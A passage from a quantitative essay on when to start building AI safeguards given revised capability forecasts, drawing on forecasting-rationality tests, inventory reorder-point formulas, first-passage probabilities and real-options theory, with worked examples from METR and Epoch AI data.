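The test is weak for AI forecasts because they have few revisions. Two years of quarterly reviews produce eight revisions, or seven successive pairs, so the correlation must exceed about 0.75 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows that combining forecasts of several events makes the test more powerful when there are few forecasts of each event. A planner could combine forecasts for several benchmarks, but benchmarks tend to move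 together, so the extra revisions would add little power.

Forecasters may also react differently to large and small news. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that forecasters of company revenue revised too little after moderate news and too much after extreme news. Averaging across all revisions could hide both errors. If people forecasting AI capabilities behave the same way, their largest revisions are the most likely to go too far.

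The test applies to averages and probabilities, but AI forecasters usually publish medians. The median of a lopsided distribution can drift slightly in a predictable direction even when the forecaster has made no mistake. A planner who wants to run the test should therefore also record a probability at each review, such as the chance of crossing the threshold by the end of 2028.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

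On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest task length that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

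Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR put its task length at about 12 hours. On 5 March, seven weeks into a one-year forecast, Cotra wrote that agents' task length would probably pass 100 hours by December. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

When the revision is split as in the running example, the higher starting point accounts for roughly half of it, measured in doublings. The January forecast implied a doubling about every five months, and keeping that pace from 12 hours in February gives about 47 hours in December. The other half requires a faster pace, with a doubling about every 3.3 months. Cotra had some reason to expect a faster pace, partly because agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler.

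If the January range followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it implied only about a 1% chance of 100 hours or more. A forecast that moves that far in seven weeks almost certainly had too narrow a range. An inaccurate median is understandable when progress is this uneven, but too narrow a range is a more serious error because a planner uses the range to set the margin.

The revision may also have gone too far. The best models had reached about 40 hours by November, and at the current pace they would reach about 52 hours by the end of the year. That is more than twice the January median, about half the March figure, and close to the 47 hours that comes from updating only the starting point. The comparison isn't quite fair to Cotra, because she was guessing at the true task length and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. If the measurements are too low by a factor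 of 2.3, the typical difference between people's completion times, the year-end figure would be above 100 hours.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, regularly updates its forecasts. Its model originally predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In 2025, an earlier version of the model predicted December 2028 for a similar milestone. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model.

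By August 2026, the group had three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, based respectively on METR's task length, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. The forecasts moved slightly earlier, and the group felt "somewhat more confident". Progress seemed to be 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. Lifland still added time for unknown mistakes, but less than before because the new model was better tested.

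The next update came less than three months later, prompted by METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

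In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI development.

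The agreement between the three methods in August was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same people chose the assumptions for all three and all three extended recent trends. Lifland also adjusted for unknown mistakes only towards later dates. Such an adjustment should widen the range in both directions unless there is good reason to think the mistakes all bias the forecast in the same direction.

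To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. These gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The choice of method therefore moved the date by more than a year, even with the new evidence.

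It would be hard to run Nordhaus's test on these forecasts. Between updates, the group changed the model, switched its main milestone from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and clarified that its dates assume development at the fastest technically feasible speed. Each change may have been an improvement, but the revised dates now reflect both new information and changes in method and definition. Running the old method on the new data before switching would separate these effects.

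### How far should one report move a forecast?

METR's estimate was uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. But METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

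Mowshowitz argued that anyone who greatly revised their forecast because of the report had been wrong beforehand. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, whereas Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. This is Nordhaus's complaint about slow reactions, and it is partly justified. But the AI Futures Project's August forecast came before Anthropic's estimate, and a surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was inefficient, because events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

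Suppose a similar report reaches the planner in the running example at month 12, when the gap is 12 points. The planner's own data give a pace of 1 point a month, with a standard error of about 0.3, and the report gives 2 points, with a standard error of 0.4. If the pace could not have changed, the planner should average the two estimates, weighted by their precision. The result is about 1.4 points a month, which puts the threshold nearly nine months away. If the pace may well have changed, the old data are a poorer guide to it. Raising their standard error to 0.6 gives 1.7 points a month and puts the threshold about seven months away. Taking the report at face value gives six months, the same time it takes to build the safeguard.

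A planner who revises the forecast only partway because the evidence is noisy has no reason to expect the next revision to go in the same direction. This makes a partial revision different from the slow reaction that Nordhaus found.

The planner also has to judge whether the new pace will last. Cotra reasons that if AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than that, because progress also depends on growth in computing power, and researchers need computing power for their experiments. She roughly estimates that the speed-up was four- to ninefold at first and is perhaps tenfold by now, since new ideas get harder to find. The help from AI would therefore have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it grows faster than that, progress will accelerate again, and a forecast that extends today's pace will underestimate later progress.

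### Plans that stop and start

Frequent revisions can disrupt planning. About a year before the threshold in the running example, a typical quarterly revision moves the forecast crossing date by around three months, even if the true pace never changes. A planner who reacted to every revision could hire security staff in spring, reassign them in summer and need them back in autumn. By then some would have left, and their replacements would need vetting.

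Suppose the planner starts work when the gap reaches the trigger and stops whenever the threshold looks further away than it did at the start. There is about a one-in-eight chance that capability won't have risen after three months. The estimated pace would then fall, lengthening the expected wait, and the planner would stop work because of an ordinary run of slow months.

The simplest remedy is to make stopping harder than starting. If the planner stops only after two such quarters in a row, the chance of stopping by accident in the first six months falls to about 1.5%. This rule could add up to three months of unnecessary work if progress really has stalled, but that will usually do much less harm than a late safeguard. The planner can also sign contracts that cover a whole stage of the work, such as fitting out the protected rooms, and decide about the next stage only when that one ends.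 A developer under commercial pressure has another reason to commit in advance, because it could otherwise use a single slow quarter as an excuse to postpone an expensive safeguard.

A plan that changes less when the forecast is revised needs a larger safety margin. Toktay and Wein describe this trade-off in manufacturing, where a factory that keeps production steady must hold more safety stock because it responds less to changes in demand. A safeguard planner who wants to avoid stopping and restarting work can begin somewhat earlier and proceed at an even rate.

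The two-review rule should not apply to starting safeguard work. Waiting a quarter to confirm that progress has sped up would use three months of a six-month lead time, and at 2 points a month the gap would shrink by 6 points.

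## Calculating the start date, once or with revised forecasts

In the running example, a planner who fixes the start date today should begin safeguard work in about month 9. A planner who keeps revising the forecast can expect to begin around month 13, with roughly the same 10% risk of being late.

These calculations take the 10% as given, since choosing it means weighing the drawbacks of starting early against the harm of starting late. The formulas represent it as z, the safety margin measured in standard deviations. On a bell curve, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so z is 1.28.

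### Fixing the date today

The planner needs the earliest plausible crossing date, meaning the date by which models have a 10% chance of having reached the threshold. After t months the expected gain is μt, and Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the standard deviation around it. The date is the t that solves:

μt + zK√(t + t²/m) = gap

The left side is a fast-case gain, which progress has a 10% chance of exceeding. This gain is 20.1 points at 12 months and 25.9 at 16 months, and it reaches the 24-point gap at about 14.7 months. Subtracting the six-month lead time gives a start date of month 8.7.

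The expected crossing is in month 24, so if progress goes as expected, this plan's margin leaves the safeguard finished about 9.3 months early. The plan also doesn't use anything the planner could learn over the next 8.7 months, including whether the forecast pace of progress was right.

### Starting at a trigger

A planner who re-forecasts continuously doesn't need to choose a date. At any moment, the planner only has to ask whether work that started now would finish in time. That depends on how far models might advance over the next six months, so t becomes the lead time L, and the equation gives a gap instead of a date:

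trigger = μL + zK√(L + L²/m)

In the running example, work starts when the gap falls to the trigger of about 11.3 points, which is 6 points of expected progress plus 5.3 points for error. With progress of one point a month, this should happen at month 12.7, leaving a margin of about 5.3 months.

The two policies use the same equation, because the trigger is the gap at which the fixed-date calculation gives a start date of today.

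The trigger saves four months of margin on average, but the planner no longer knows in advance when work will start. The gap has about a one-in-eight chance of reaching the trigger by month 7, and about a one-in-six chance of still not having reached it by month 20. A finance department would probably prefer the fixed date. But the trigger has about a one-in-four chance of starting work before month 8.7, mostly in cases where the fixed plan would risk finishing late.

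### Why a distant threshold needs no larger margin

If the planner fixes the start date today, the margin has to cover all the forecast error that accumulates before the crossing. With a trigger, the margin only has to cover the error that arises while the safeguard is being built. Most of the error occurs before work starts, and the trigger adjusts for it. If models improve quickly for several months, the gap shrinks sooner and the planner starts earlier.

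| Gap today | Margin with a fixed date | Margin with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 5.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 24 points | 9.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 36 points | 12.9 months | 5.3 months |
| 48 points | 16.4 months | 5.3 months |

At 12 points, the two policies give nearly the same start date, because work has to start within a month under either one. At 48 points, the fixed date requires 11 more months of margin than the revised one.

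The error from misjudging the pace also matters less, accounting for a fifth of the variance at six months compared with nearly 40% at 14.7 months. Keeping all the data collected along the way would help slightly more, lowering the trigger from 11.3 points to 11.1.

### The same formula in inventory control

Shops and factories solved this problem long ago. They have to reorder goods before the shelf is empty, because the supplier takes time to deliver and customers don't buy at a steady rate. The stock level at which they place the order is the *reorder point*. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, a set of teaching notes, gives it as:

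reorder point = Lμ + zσ√L

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand per period, and L is the supplier's delivery time. The first term covers expected sales while the order is on its way, and the second is the safety stock. For safeguards, the capability gap replaces the stock on the shelf and capability gains replace sales. Running out of stock corresponds to models crossing the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

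Willems's version omits only the L²/m term, which accounts for error in the estimated average. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017) show in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* that leaving it out makes safety stocks too small. Their corrected reorder point is identical to the trigger formula.

The correction can be large when data are scarce. Prak and colleagues simulated a shop that aimed for a 95% chance of not running out, with deliveries taking four periods. When the shop estimated demand from eight past periods and ignored the error in that estimate, its chance was only 89%, so it ran out more than twice as often as intended. In the running example, ignoring the estimation error would lower the trigger to 10.7 points and raise the risk of lateness from 10% to nearly 13%.

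Prak and colleagues also allow for error in the estimated volatility by taking z from Student's t distribution. For 24 months of data, this raises z from 1.28 to 1.32, which raises the trigger only to 11.4 points.

The comparison has limits. A shop reorders the same product many times, so it can adjust its safety stock based on how often it ran out. A planner usually gets one crossing per threshold, so if the safeguard is late, nobody can tell whether the formula was wrong or the planner was unlucky. The planner also has to estimate the gap to the threshold, whereas a shop can count its stock.

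### Models that cross early in the lead time

The trigger formula uses only the forecast of capability at the end of the six months, so it omits cases in which the random walk crosses the threshold earlier and then falls back below it.

Statisticians have a large literature on this type of problem. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models in which an event happens when a random process first reaches a boundary. Applications include the time until an inventory runs out and the length of a strike. In the strike model, the process is the distance between the two sides' demands, and they reach agreement when it falls to zero.

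Giner and Smyth (2016), in *statmod*, give the cumulative probability of the inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes the first crossing when the pace is known, as a sum of two terms. With G for the gap at which work starts and Φ for the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, the chance of a crossing within the lead time is:

Φ((μL − G)/(K√L)) + e^(2μG/K²) × Φ(−(G + μL)/(K√L))

The first term is the chance that capability is above the threshold at the end of the lead time. The second is the chance that it crossed the threshold earlier but fell back below it by then. With a gap of 11.3 points, the terms are 7.6% and 2.9%, for a total of about 10.5%. The first term is below 10% because the trigger includes an allowance for error in the pace, while this formula assumes the planner knows the pace exactly.

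If the planner has to estimate the pace from 24 months of data, the total risk at a trigger of 11.3 points is about 13%. Raising the trigger to 11.9 points brings the risk back to 10% and means starting less than three weeks earlier. The same correction moves the fixed start date from month 8.7 to about month 8.1. The second term overstates the risk because a real record cannot fall, so the true risk at 11.3 points is probably between 10% and 13%.

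The second term of this formula can cause errors in a spreadsheet because it multiplies a very large number by a very small one. At the trigger, it is about 22,000 times 1.3 millionths. Giner and Smyth found that several existing software packages gave wrong answers in more extreme cases. Their own method avoids the problem by working with logarithms.

### Reviews every few months

Continuous re-forecasting is an ideal. Suppose the planner reviews the forecast every three months and finds the gap just above the trigger. The next chance to start is three months away, so the safeguard will be ready in nine months, not six. The trigger therefore has to cover the lead time plus the review interval:

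trigger = μ(L + R) + zK√((L + R) + (L + R)²/m)

| Review interval | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 11.3 points |
| 1 month | 12.8 points |
| 3 months | 15.8 points |
| 6 months | 20.1 points |
| 12 months | 28.8 points |

Willems makes the same substitution for shops that check their stock at fixed intervals. With annual reviews, the trigger is larger than today's 24-point gap, so a planner who can start work only at a review would have to start now.

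With quarterly reviews, work starts in month 10 or 11 on average. Watching the trigger continuously gains the planner four months over a fixed date, so reviewing it only quarterly loses about half of that gain.

However, the formula is cautious because it caps the risk of lateness at 10% for the worst case, in which the gap was only just above the trigger at the previous review. Usually the gap falls below the trigger partway through a quarter, so the planner starts with more room than necessary, and the average risk is only about 5%. A planner who will accept an average risk of 10% could lower the trigger to about 14 points and would then start around month 12 on average.

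The planner can also use the review to schedule a later start. If a quarterly review finds a gap of 15 points, the fixed-date equation gives an earliest plausible crossing in 8.5 months, so work needs to begin in 2.5 months. The planner can move that date forward if a strong new model comes out.

In lecture slides for an MIT logistics course, Caplice notes that continuous review gives the same level of service with less safety stock, while periodic review makes workloads predictable and lets a company coordinate its orders. The slides also separate collecting information from making a decision. A safeguard planner could use that distinction by keeping the quarterly meetings and adding a review after each new record, since the record changes only when a developer releases a stronger model. For public models, this would be nearly as good as continuous review.

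### Measurement error in the trigger

The trigger compares a number with the measured gap, and the measurement may be wrong. The variance of the measurement error, S², adds to the others:

trigger = μL + z√(K²(L + L²/m) + S²)

An error of 4 points raises the trigger from 11.3 to 13.3 points, so work starts about two months earlier. This error is about as large as the forecast error over six months, but including it increases the margin by only 40% because the variances add, not the standard deviations. Quarterly reviews raise the trigger further, to 17.5 points.

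Uncertainty about which score marks the danger has the same effect. Adding another 4 points for this uncertainty would raise the trigger under continuous review from 13.3 to 14.9.

If S rose to 6 points as models exhausted a benchmark's hard tasks, measurement error alone would raise the trigger to 15.3. A planner should therefore recalculate the trigger whenever the measurements get worse, even if the estimated pace and volatility haven't changed. The trigger can rise enough to reach the measured gap even when the gap itself hasn't changed. That is still a good reason to start, because the planner has become less sure that the threshold is far away.

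Noise also causes false alarms. A planner who acts on the first reading below the trigger will sometimes start because one model had a lucky benchmark run. Measuring more often creates more chances for this, so work will on average start a little earlier than the formula suggests. Averaging the latest few measurements makes false alarms less likely.

Lee and Whitmore point out that in most applications nobody can observe the underlying process directly. Doctors, for example, can't measure a patient's overall health, so they follow markers that change with it, such as a blood-cell count. Benchmark scores are similar markers of dangerous capabilities.

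### How lead time, volatility and pace change the answer

Each row below changes one thing about the running example, except the last, which raises both the pace and the volatility. The trigger assumes continuous review and no measurement error.

| Case | Fixed start date | Trigger | Expected start with the trigger | Margin with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Month 8.7 | 11.3 points | Month 12.7 | 5.3 months |
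| Lead time of 3 months | Month 11.7 | 6.5 points | Month 17.5 | 3.5 months |
| Lead time of 12 months | Month 2.7 | 20.1 points | Month 3.9 | 8.1 months |
| Volatility of 0.75 | Month 12.5 | 8.6 points | Month 15.4 | 2.6 months |
| Volatility of 3 | Month 3.8 | 16.5 points | Month 7.5 | 10.5 months |
| Pace of 0.5 points a month | Month 16.6 | 8.3 points | Month 31.5 | 10.5 months |
| Pace of 2 points a month | Month 2.7 | 17.3 points | Month 3.4 | 2.6 months |
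| Pace of 2 and volatility of 2.5 | Month 1.1 | 20.8 points | Month 1.6 | 4.4 months |

Re-forecasting helps most when the threshold is many lead times away. At half a point a month, the trigger delays the expected start by 15 months. With a 12-month lead time, it delays the start by only about one month, because the planner has little time to learn anything before work has to begin. Making a safeguard quicker to build therefore lets the planner start later and base the start date on a better forecast.

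Doubling the volatility doubles the margin, but doubling the lead time increases it by only about half, since good and bad months have longer to cancel out. Because the lead time is also six months longer, the planner has to start nearly nine months earlier in total.

The trigger would also be higher if surprises in progress carried over from one month to the next (autocorrelation). If they carried over as strongly as in the model Farmer and Lafond fitted to forecast errors for technology costs, the trigger would be about 12.9 points.

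### When work has to begin now

If the trigger is already larger than the gap, the planner should start immediately. In the running example, this applies to any safeguard with a lead time longer than 14.7 months, the earliest plausible crossing date from the fixed-date calculation.

For a lead time of 18 months, the trigger is 28.8 points. If the gap is 24 points, even a safeguard started today has about a 24% chance of being late. Waiting three months for a better forecast would raise that to more than a third. The new forecast might show that progress had slowed, and the planner could then slow the work down, but the planner can't recover the three months if progress has continued at the same pace.

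Maintenance engineers use a similar rule. In *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018), a maintenance team inspects a machine at intervals and orders a spare part once wear passes a level set below the point of failure. If the machine could fail before the next inspection, the team orders at once. A safeguards team could likewise ask at each review whether starting at the next review would be too late.

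Safeguards built in stages can have more than one trigger. Suppose the physical groundwork for securing model weights takes 24 months and activation takes six. The whole project then has a lead time of 30 months and a trigger of about 46 points, which is nearly four years of progress at the example's pace. Activation alone has a trigger of 11.3 points. With a gap of 24 points, the planner is already late with the groundwork and should begin it now. Doing so doesn't commit the planner to activation, and that decision isn't due for about a year.

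A planner who is already past the trigger can also reduce the trigger, most directly by shortening the lead time. A temporary measure that is quick to put in place, such as restricting who can use the model, may provide cover until the full safeguard is ready.

### A trial on Epoch AI's index

Real scores allow a rough test of both policies. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Suppose a planner had set a threshold at 174 and needed six months to build the safeguard.

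In April 2025 the record was 147, 27 points below the threshold. Epoch AI's scores had risen by an average of 1.5 points a month over the previous seven months, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. At that rate, the expected crossing was in October 2026, close to the actual date. But seven months of data is very little, and the earliest plausible crossing was only eight and a half months away. A planner who fixed the start date then would have started work in July 2025 and finished in January 2026, ten months before any model needed the safeguard.

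A planner using the trigger would have waited until 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record to 161.7. That left a gap of 12.3 points, which was below the trigger of 14.3. The trigger was calculated from 19 months of data, in which the average gain was 1.3 points a month and its standard deviation was about 1.8. The safeguard would have been ready on 23 October, less than three weeks before the newsletter came out.

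At the average pace up to April, models would have needed another nine months to reach 174, but they took less than seven. A planner who allowed no margin would still have been waiting to start in July. The trigger's margin was barely large enough. Anthropic presumably had the model for some time before releasing it, so a safeguard against theft of the weights might have been late.

One case can't validate a policy, and this one relies on hindsight. The threshold is 174 only because a model scored 174, and a planner in April 2025 would not have had these scores because Epoch AI published them later. Still, the trial suggests that the running example's volatility of 1.5 points is realistic, or even slightly low for an index whose record score rises in jumps.

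### If the pace doubles after work starts

The formula assumes a constant pace throughout the lead time. Suppose the planner starts work at the trigger, with a gap of 11.3 points, and the pace doubles the next day. Models gain 12 points on average over the next six months, which is more than the gap, and the chance of being late rises from 10% to nearly 60%. If the pace instead doubles halfway through the lead time, the chance is about 29%.

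Further reviews won't solve this problem. If the planner sees after two months that AI progress has sped up, the safeguard work will already be under way, and the planner can only speed up that work or persuade the developer to hold the model back.

Re-forecasting works somewhat better than a fixed plan if the pace doubles well before work starts. Suppose it doubles today, so that models are expected to reach the threshold in month 12 instead of month 24. The fixed plan still starts work in month 8.7 and finishes nearly three months late. A planner using the trigger sees the gap closing faster and starts in about month 5.7. The safeguard is then ready in month 11.7, but this leaves almost no margin before the expected crossing, so the chance of being late is still close to one in two.

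The simplest protection is to calculate the trigger as if the pace had already doubled, which raises it from 11.3 to 17.3 points. But if the pace stays at 1 point a month, work then starts six months earlier than necessary. Assigning a probability to a doubling allows a smaller increase. If there is a 10% chance that the pace doubles as soon as work starts, the 11.3-point trigger has about a 15% risk of lateness. Raising the trigger to 12.4 points brings that risk back to 10%, and work starts about a month earlier. If the chance of a doubling is 25%, the trigger should be about 13.9 points.

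There is little evidence for choosing that probability. Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 and found that the pace of progress nearly doubled once, around April 2024, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. One such change in about five years would suggest roughly a 10% chance in any six-month period. If METR's estimate is right that the pace at Anthropic has nearly doubled again since October 2025, the chance would be higher, perhaps towards 20%. Further accelerations would also be more likely than the record implies if AI speeds up its own development.

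## When waiting for a better forecast pays

A planner should wait another month for a better forecast if the benefit of avoiding early work is likely to outweigh the harm from added lateness. The same comparison also shows how much risk of lateness to tolerate, which has so far been set at 10% in the running example without justification.

### Choosing the tolerated risk from two costs

Let c_e be the cost of having the safeguard ready one month before models cross the threshold, and c_l the cost of having it ready one month after. Suppose a planner considers finishing a month later, and p is the chance that models will already have crossed by then. With probability 1 − p, the planner saves a month of earliness. With probability p, the planner adds a month of lateness. The delay is worthwhile on average while

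c_e × (1 − p) > c_l × p

Every further delay raises p, so the expected saving shrinks and the expected loss grows. The planner should stop delaying when the two sides are equal, which happens at

p = c_e / (c_e + c_l)

Newsagents face the same problem when they decide how many papers to order, because an unsold copy and a missed sale cost them different amounts.

Tolerating a 10% risk of being late therefore implies that a late month costs nine times as much as an early one. Suppose an early month costs $1 million and a late month $9 million. If the gap is 15 points, a planner who starts now has a 1.4% chance of being late. Waiting a month saves about $1 million and adds about $0.13 million to the expected cost of being late. At a gap of 8 points, waiting saves $0.7 million and adds $2.8 million to that cost. The two amounts are equal at the trigger of 11.3 points.

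| Cost of a late month, in early months | Best risk of lateness | Trigger | Expected start with the trigger | Fixed start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.0 points | Month 18.0 | Month 18.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 8.8 points | Month 15.2 | Month 12.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 11.3 points | Month 12.7 | Month 8.7 |
| 99 | 1% | 15.6 points | Month 8.4 | Month 4.5 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 18.7 points | Month 5.3 | Month 2.4 |

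The start date is not very sensitive to the cost ratio. Raising the ratio from 9 to 99 makes the start a little over four months earlier. If a planner can't decide whether lateness is 50 or 100 times as bad as earliness, the choice changes the start date by only about one month, so a rough guess is good enough for most purposes.

The bottom rows are less reliable than the top ones because they depend on the far tail of a bell curve, and 24 months of data can't show how often one-in-a-thousand surprises happen.

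### When lateness could be catastrophic

If the danger is a rare disaster, c_l is the chance of that disaster in an unprotected month multiplied by the damage. If the chance is 1% and the damage is $10 billion, a late month costs $100 million on average, 100 times as much as an early month, and the trigger is 15.6 points. If the damage is $1 trillion instead, the trigger is 21.3 points. Two people whose damage estimates differ by a factor of 100 would therefore start less than six months apart.

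That calculation assumes a constant pace. If there is also a 10% chance that the pace doubles as soon as work starts, the triggers rise to 17.8 and 24.7 points. The second is larger than today's gap of 24 points, so a planner who thinks a trillion-dollar disaster is possible should start immediately.

Some losses don't grow with each month that safeguards are late. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights in the first unprotected week will still have them after the developer improves its security. If being late at all costs a fixed amount F, the planner should finish when the chance of a crossing in the coming month, given that none has happened yet, reaches c_e/F. With F at $50 million and c_e at $1 million, this threshold is 2%. For a planner who fixes the date today, the monthly chance reaches 2% in about month 12, so work should start in month 6.

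A planner who objects to putting a price on a pandemic, as many people will, can instead calculate the cost ratio that a proposed start date implies. Starting at 11.3 points implies that a month without protection is only nine times as bad as a month of paying for an idle safeguard. If that ratio seems too low for the threat, the planner should start earlier.

### When the developer can hold the model back

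A developer that reliably holds back a model until the safeguard is ready loses revenue if the safeguard is late. If each month of delay costs three times as much as finishing a month early, the best risk of finishing late is 25%, and work can start around month 15.

But holding back a model can be expensive. If the delay costs a large company $99 million a month in sales, and an early safeguard costs $1 million, the best risk of being late is again 1%. Being able to pause makes lateness safer, but a company with a lot of revenue at stake would still have good reason to start early.

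The pause could also fail if someone steals the model or the company gives in to commercial pressure. Suppose a month's delay costs $9 million, the pause has a 5% chance of failing, and an unprotected month does $100 million of expected harm. Then c_l is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 100, or about $13.6 million, and the best risk falls only from 10% to 7%. If an unprotected month does $10 billion of expected harm, the chance of failure accounts for nearly all of c_l, and the best risk is 0.2%.

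The answer also depends on whose losses the planner counts. The developer pays for early work and loses revenue from a delay, while most of the harm from a failed pause falls on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tolerate later safeguards than a government would want.

### What early work costs and what it buys

The cost of an early month has several parts:

- The developer has to run and maintain a finished safeguard that no model needs yet.
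- The people who built it could have worked on a nearer threat. This may cost more than their salaries if few people have the right skills.
- Models change. A filter built for a chatbot may need a redesign for an agent that works on its own for days.
- The work may turn out to have been unnecessary, because the threat never appeared or somebody else dealt with it.

The risk of a redesign can be large enough to justify starting later. If each month that finished work sits idle carries a 5% chance that new models make $10 million of it useless, the cost of being early, c_e, rises from $1 million to $1.5 million a month. With the cost of being late still at $9 million a month, the best risk of being late to accept rises from 10% to 14%, and the planner should start about a month later.

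The developer also learns from early work how to shorten later work. By running a filter on today's models, the team can measure how many harmless requests it blocks and fix that before the filter is needed. If early work cuts the remaining lead time from six months to three, the trigger falls from 11.3 points to 6.5.

Early work also gives the planner a better estimate of the lead time itself. So far, the six months have been certain. If the lead time has a standard deviation of s months, the trigger becomes

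trigger = μL + z√(K²(L + L²/m) + μ²s²)

When s is 4 months, the trigger is 13.3 points. A pilot project that reduced s to 1 month would lower the trigger to 11.4 points, so the planner could wait about two months longer before committing to the full safeguard.

Economists have also found that an uncertain build time is a reason to start earlier. Jeon proved this for any distribution of build times when a firm invests to earn revenue. Jeon and Nishihara build on that proof to show that the firm can replace the uncertain build time with a single certain one and make the same investment decision, and that it can approximate the answer without knowing the full distribution. The reason differs for a safeguard planner, for whom finishing late is worse than finishing early by the same amount.

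### The case for waiting

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) gives the standard argument for waiting. An investor who makes an irreversible decision now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and should count the value of that chance as part of the cost of acting.

McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper begins with the example of a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building would permanently damage the park, but the government can reverse a decision to wait at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

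They calculate that amount for a project with a fixed cost F and a value that drifts randomly. The investor should wait until the value reaches

F × ε / (ε − 1)

Here ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ, where σ is the volatility of the project's value, α its growth rate and ρ the interest rate. With σ² = 0.02, α = 0 and ρ = 0.02, ε is 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project is now worth exactly its cost, the right to build it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

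Building a safeguard is also partly irreversible, because the developer can't recover the salaries it has paid or resell a filter designed for its own model. The rule p = c_e/(c_e + c_l) leaves out the value of waiting, because it compares starting now with starting at one fixed later time. A planner who waits a month can reassess then, and can wait longer if progress has stalled.

In the running example, where each month late is nine times as bad as each month early, including this option lowers the best trigger from 11.3 points to about 10. Work starts a little over a month later, with about a one-in-six chance of being late, and the planner's expected loss falls by only about 5%. The real benefit may be even smaller, because most of the option's value comes from the chance that a random walk will move away from the threshold again, and a real record can't fall.

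Waiting is also worth less when the opportunity might disappear. McDonald and Siegel allow for a chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless, and find that this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the example above, a 10% chance per year raises ρ from 0.02 to 0.12 and ε from 2 to 4, so the investor should wait only until the project is worth a third more than it costs. A safeguard planner loses the opportunity when a model crosses the threshold, and then also has to deal with the harm. The case for waiting is strongest when the threshold is probably many years away.

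### Why a long build time can reverse the argument

In the canal example, the investor gets the project as soon as they decide to pay for it. In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added a build time, modeling a firm that decides to build a plant, waits several years for it to open, and can abandon it later if prices fall. They found that a lag can reduce the effect of uncertainty on an investment, according to *Investment Lags* (Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck, 2014).

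Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) explain the reason more fully in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*. They modelled an electricity company that has to meet growing but uncertain demand. Unused capacity costs the company $100 per kilowatt each year, and a shortage costs $250. They compared build times of one and eight years, and raised the volatility of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts.

With a one-year build time, higher volatility delayed the next plant by about a year on average. The company waited until demand exceeded its capacity by about 440 megawatts, compared with 70 when demand was steady. Most economists expected this result. Bar-Ilan and colleagues cite Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 survey for the finding that uncertainty reduces investment. But with an eight-year build time, higher volatility made the company start slightly earlier.

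A company that can build a plant instantly doesn't risk a shortage, because it can add one as soon as demand jumps. Its only risk is being stuck with a plant it doesn't need, so it waits. If building takes a long time, the company could also run short for years while it builds. Uncertainty raises both risks, but the risk of an unneeded plant favors starting later, while the risk of a shortage favors starting earlier.

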